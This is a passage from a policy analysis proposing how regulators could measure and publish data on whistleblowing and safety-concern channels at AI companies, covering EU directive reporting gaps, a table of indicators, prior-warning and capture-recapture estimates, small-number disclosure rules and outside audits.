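States must report these figures only "if they are available at a central level", so a country whose ministries each keep their own records may have nothing to send. The list leaves out reports made inside companies, how long authorities took to respond, and retaliation. It also measures harm only in money, so a dangerous near miss that caused no financial loss would not add to the damage figure.

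Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, a legal review by a US whistleblower organisation, found that 20 of the 27 national laws substantially met its transparency standard, which draws on Article 27. Six partly met it, and Malta's did not. But NEIWA (2026), a network of the authorities that handle whistleblower reports, says that many countries send the Commission incomplete data, and that the data are often not comparable.

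The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) covers whether national laws match the EU whistleblower directive but not how they work in practice, because the laws were new and meaningful information was lacking. Only three countries had passed them by the 2021 deadline. The directive also called for an assessment of the laws' impact by December 2025, but the Commission was still gathering evidence in April 2026. That month, Nowers and Terracol's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026) urged the Commission to publish each country's annual figures.

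Other reviewers have found the same gap. *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) describes a lack of systematic data collection, and Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* says that poor data make national systems less effective. The EESC, an EU advisory body, calls for data on follow-up as well as outcomes in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. NEIWA wants the directive to require the authorities themselves to collect and publish standardised data. A rule for AI companies would also need to specify who supplies each figure and how they calculate it.

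### A data set for AI companies

Voluntary guidance already goes further than either law. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025) gives organisations a framework for assessing their own channels. Its indicators include types of report, users' trust, retaliation and resources, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *TI & TI Ireland Publish New Guidance and Blog* (2025). U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists staff surveys and case counts among the ways to check an internal system. AIWI would add how often reporters appeal.

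The table below adapts these ideas to an AI company. "Proposed here" marks anything that goes beyond the precedents named, although some organisations may already collect something similar. The assessor is an outside body that the regulator approves and that can see the company's records.

| Item and definition | Denominator | Supplier | How a company could game it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
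| Concerns by severity and channel: any warning that a system or practice could cause harm, including informal ones | All staff and contractors | Intermediary and managers | Call warnings "questions", or grade them as minor | English guardians' case data; managers' tallies proposed here |
| Days to acknowledgement, decision and verified fix | All concerns received that year, including open ones | Intermediary; assessor checks fixes | Announce a fix without testing it | EU and Scottish time limits; verified fix proposed here |
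| Reason for closure: fixed, risk accepted, unfounded, too little information, or withdrawn | All closed concerns | Whoever made the decision | Move rejected concerns into "too little information" | Scottish outcomes; finer categories proposed here |
| Reporters' pay, role and employment after 6, 12 and 24 months | Named reporters, compared with matched colleagues | Company payroll, linked by the assessor | Choose colleagues who are also doing badly | Proposed here |
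| Staff survey on problems seen, raised and kept quiet | All staff, contractors and recent leavers | Independent survey body | Press staff to give good answers | NHS Staff Survey; wider coverage proposed here |
| Test reports that reach someone able to act | All test reports sent | Assessor | Spot the tests and treat them better | Soltes's study; regular tests for a regulator proposed here |
| Recommendations that management refuses, with reasons | All the intermediary's recommendations | Intermediary | Accept them and do nothing | Millstone |
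| Prior-warning rate | All serious incidents discovered | Assessor | Define "incident" or "warning" narrowly | Proposed here |

California's SB 53 does not require most of these figures. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, but that review concerns only which models and developers the act covers. Requiring all of the figures would probably take a new law.

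### Counting informal concerns

The table defines a concern by what the person says, whether or not they fill in a form. Otherwise, a company could reduce its total by steering concerns into conversations that nobody counts. An engineer who tells a manager in a corridor that a safety test was too weak has raised a concern, but an engineer who asks who approves safety tests has not.

The intermediary could keep a tally of informal concerns without names, recording only the month, the severity and whether a manager knows. Managers would keep a similar tally, but they have less reason to keep it honestly than the intermediary does.

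The staff survey provides a check on the managers' tallies. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 staff answer, and 54 say they raised a safety concern in the past year. If the other 400 are similar, about 90 people raised one. If the tallies show only 50 concerns, some of the gap may come from colleagues who raised a problem together, but the assessor would have good reason to look for conversations that managers left out.

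Severity ratings are also open to manipulation, so the person who raises a concern and the company should each grade it by the worst plausible result if the concern is right. If staff call 12 concerns severe and the company agrees about only three, the regulator can ask about the other nine. Staff will sometimes exaggerate, but the company would have to explain why it disagreed.

### From acknowledgement to a verified fix

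The EU directive requires companies to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Scottish boards measure the time to a full response. A company could meet both standards without fixing the reported problem.

A third measure should be the time until someone outside the responsible team has checked that the fix works. If a safeguard failed a test, for example, that person would run the test again. For each year's concerns, the company should report the share it had fixed, closed for another reason or left open after 30, 90 and 180 days, because an average based only on closed concerns looks better when the hardest ones stay open.

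Many AI safety concerns will end in disagreement. An engineer may think a test is inadequate, while an executive considers it good enough to release the model. "Risk accepted" describes this outcome better than "upheld" or "not upheld", and the record should include the job title of whoever accepted the risk. If the model later causes the harm the engineer predicted, the company cannot say the concern was unfounded.

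Management should also have to answer every recommendation from the intermediary, as at Millstone, and give reasons for any refusal. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that managers are careless, because the intermediary can be wrong. A target of zero refusals would do harm, since the intermediary could meet it by recommending only what managers already wanted. A regulator would learn more from how many refused recommendations concerned severe risks, and how many accepted ones the company had not carried out six months after accepting them.

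Test reports would show whether concerns reach anyone who can act on them, as Soltes's test reports did for company hotlines. The assessor should send only a few each year, because frequent tests may lead the people who run the channel to suspect that a real warning is another test.

### Following reporters' careers

NEIWA points out that exclusion from opportunities, damaged reputations and stalled careers are especially hard to identify and prove as retaliation. The law often does not help much with this. Government Accountability Project judged that 14 of the 27 national laws in the EU failed its standard for a fair burden of proof. Comparing people who reported with similar colleagues who did not can reveal a pattern, even when no one can prove why a particular person missed a promotion.

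The share of reporters who have left the company, which AIWI wants published, means little unless it is compared with the share of matched colleagues who have left, because many people leave for ordinary reasons. Suppose 30% of reporters (9 of 30) have left after two years, against 20% of matched colleagues (18 of 90). With groups this small, reporters' true departure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower than their colleagues' to 28 points higher, so a regulator would need data from several years or several companies.

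The assessor should match reporters with colleagues on job level, type of work, length of service, pay and the last performance rating before they raised the concern, because later ratings could be part of the punishment. It should also choose colleagues from other teams, because if a manager punishes a whole team, the reporter's treatment will look normal next to that of teammates. Pay has to include share grants, which can be worth far more than a lost bonus.

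The intermediary could give the assessor the names of reporters who consent, while the company supplies payroll records for all its staff. The assessor would link the two and return only totals. Human resources staff should not do this matching, because they would need a list of everyone who had reported. Anonymous reporters and those who refuse consent would be missing from the totals, and they may be the people with the most to fear. The assessor should therefore publish how many reporters it could not follow.

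A gap between the two groups would not prove retaliation either. Some people raise concerns because they have already lost faith in the company, and might have left anyway. The assessor could interview those who left to find out why they did.

### How often staff warned of incidents in advance

If 20 serious incidents become known in a year, by any route, and staff had raised 7 of them beforehand, the prior-warning rate is 7 / 20, or 35%.

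The rate helps to show whether a fall in the number of concerns means that the company is safer or that staff are less willing to speak up. Suppose concerns halve the next year. If the company has half as many problems, it might have 10 incidents, and staff would have warned of three or four of them. The rate would still be about 35%. If staff are half as willing to speak up, there might be 20 incidents again, but staff would have warned of only three or four. The rate would drop to about 18%.

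With numbers this small, chance alone could produce that drop. The 95% interval around 7 out of 20 runs from about 18% to 57%. One year's rate is therefore a reason to ask questions, but a change over several years is stronger evidence.

A low rate can also have an innocent cause, because people can't warn of a problem they haven't noticed. For each of the 13 incidents without a warning, the assessor should ask the people who worked on the system whether any of them had seen it coming. If someone had foreseen five of the 13, then staff noticed 12 of the 20 problems and raised seven, or 58%. Those five would be the clearest evidence of silence. People would need protection to admit that they had kept quiet about something that later went wrong.

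The rate can also mislead because it omits warnings that prevented incidents. Suppose a company has 30 hazards that would each cause an incident if nobody acted. Staff warn of 17, and managers fix 10 of those in time. The other 20 hazards cause incidents, 7 of which had a warning, so the rate is 35%, although staff warned of 57% of the hazards. If managers had fixed all 17, there would have been 13 incidents, none with a warning, and the resulting rate of zero would have wrongly suggested that staff had stayed silent.

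The regulator should therefore read the rate alongside the number of verified fixes. The seven incidents that staff had warned about also matter individually, because the company had a chance to prevent each one and the assessor can find out why it didn't.

A company could lower the number of missed warnings by not counting vague ones, or raise it by counting every general safety complaint as a warning. The assessor should set a rule before seeing the cases. For example, a warning could count if it identified the system and the kind of failure at least a day before the incident. Two people could apply the rule separately and publish how often they disagreed.

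### Estimating problems that nobody has found

The prior-warning rate covers only problems that became incidents. A regulator can also compare the problems staff raise with those auditors find. Suppose staff raised 12 distinct problems, auditors found 15, and 6 were on both lists. Together they found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 problems.

The overlap gives an estimate of how many exist. Auditors found 6 of the 12 problems that staff had raised, or half. If they also found half of all the other problems, the 15 they found are half of the total, so about 30 exist:

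12 × 15 / 6 = 30

That leaves about nine that neither group found. The estimate also suggests that staff raised 12 of the 30, or 40%.

Ideally the estimate does not depend on how willing staff are to report problems. If fear cut their list from 12 problems to 4, auditors would still find half of those, or 2, on average. The estimate would still be 30 (4 × 15 / 2). The regulator would see that the number of problems had stayed the same while staff were reporting fewer of them.

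But this works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that auditors are no more likely to find a problem staff raised than one they didn't. In practice, both groups tend to find the problems that are easiest to see. Suppose the company has 60 problems, 20 obvious and 40 obscure. Staff raise 10 obvious problems and 2 obscure ones, and auditors find 12 obvious and 3 obscure. If the lists share as many obvious problems as expected by chance, and no obscure ones, 6 problems will be on both. The formula then gives 30, half the true number.

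If auditors read staff concerns before deciding where to look, the overlap would be even larger and the estimate even lower. The estimate can also be too high if the company fixes problems as soon as staff raise them, because auditors who arrive later cannot find those problems and the overlap shrinks. An overlap of 2 instead of 6 would give an estimate of 90.

To keep the sources as separate as possible, the assessor should choose audit sites at random and withhold staff concerns from the auditors until the audits are finished. It should also compare problems as they stood on a single date, using records of anything the company has since fixed. Estimating obvious and obscure problems separately would help, but in the example no obscure problem is on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. The assessor could then report only that there were too few matches to estimate how many obscure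 problems remained.

Small numbers add further uncertainty. One fewer match would raise the original estimate from 30 to 36, and one more would lower it to about 26. Publishing the size of each list and the overlap between them would be more honest than publishing "30 problems" alone.

### Rules for publishing small numbers

Few people work on safety at an AI company, so even a table without names can identify someone. INWO tells Scottish boards to make sure nobody can work out who was involved, and allows them to publish less when there are few cases. It does not set a minimum number of cases.

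INWO sometimes publishes counts of one. Its statistics for 2025–26 list a single case about Healthcare Improvement Scotland, which had 593 staff in the earlier report. In an organisation of that size, the count alone reveals little about who came forward. The person would be easier to identify if the table also gave the subject of the case, especially if only one team worked on that subject.

A regulator could ban companies from publishing any count from one to four, but readers can often work out a hidden number. Suppose a company reports 14 concerns, including 7 about security, 6 about testing and "fewer than five" about biological risks. Subtraction shows that there was exactly one about biological risks, so the company would have to merge that category with another. Similarly, if it publishes 9 concerns for the first three quarters and 10 for the year, readers can tell that one person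 came forward in the last quarter.

A minimum group size of five does not always protect the people who report. If a company reports that all five people who raised concerns about biological risks have since left, anyone who knows who the five were learns that each of them left. The rule should also cover results that are the same for everyone in a small group. Published tables should not break severity down by team or month, although the regulator may need that detail.

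Publication might also deter people from reporting, even if nobody could identify them. The number of concerns raised in Scotland fell by a quarter between 2021–22 and 2024–25, while boards were publishing annual reports, but the first year may have included a backlog and nobody has shown that publication caused the fall. Publication may put companies off too if journalists treat a high total as a scandal. The staff survey could ask whether people knew that figures would be published and whether this affected their decision about reporting. If many say it did, the regulator could publish less often or in less detail.

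### Pooling, confidential filing and outside audit

Hiding small numbers protects reporters but leaves the public with little evidence. If a company has eight named reporters a year and none suffers detriment, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. Pooling five such companies gives 40 reporters and lowers that limit to 7%.

A pooled figure can hide the company that most needs attention. If five companies have eight reporters each, and one company harms six of its reporters while the others harm none, the pooled rate is 15%. Companies can also subtract their own figures from the total, so in a pool of two, each would learn the other's exact result. Pooling one company's figures over five years avoids both problems, but is slow. A company that began in 2027 would not have five years of reporters until the end of 2031, and the last of them would not reach the 24-month check until 2033.

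Confidential filing lets the regulator see each company's figures straight away, while the public sees totals that identify nobody. It also addresses much of the concern about trade secrets and security. A count of refused recommendations would not help a competitor, but a description of a severe concern might reveal an unreleased model or a weakness attackers could use. The regulator could receive such details in confidence and publish a broad category after the company has fixed the problem.

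LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* similarly suggests that a formal government channel for individual disclosures could ease companies' concerns about trade secrets, especially if the agency in charge already handles sensitive information. Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Routine filings about risks that involve no suspected violation would need their own secrecy rules.

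Under confidential filing, the regulator could do nothing with the data and outsiders would not know. EU countries have been required to send figures to the European Commission for years, and campaigners are still asking it to publish them. The law should specify which totals the regulator must publish and when. It could also require the regulator to report how many times it questioned a company about its figures.

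Pooling or filing figures does not verify them. INWO's national review covers how boards report concerns but does not analyse the concerns themselves. Even simple totals can be wrong. INWO corrected its count for 2021–22 from 102 to 106 and for 2022–23 from 92 to 91, but the table of boards in the same report still adds up to the old totals. A company with a reason to undercount can easily make larger errors than these honest officials did.

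An outside auditor could read the files, ask reporters whether the company's account is right, and look for concerns that were never logged. At a company with 60 cases a year, the auditor could check every one. AIWI considers a regular independent audit the ideal way to review a reporting system. But staff may avoid an intermediary if they think an auditor will learn their names, so the auditor should see names only with consent. To keep the auditor independent, its contract should ban other work for the company, as the Millstone overseer's did.

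Audit is the most expensive of these remedies and the hardest to do without. A regulator could begin with confidential filing and a yearly audit at each company. It could publish each company's figures for response times, test reports and the staff survey where the numbers are large enough, and pool the data on reporters' careers across companies until there were enough reporters to publish separate figures for each.
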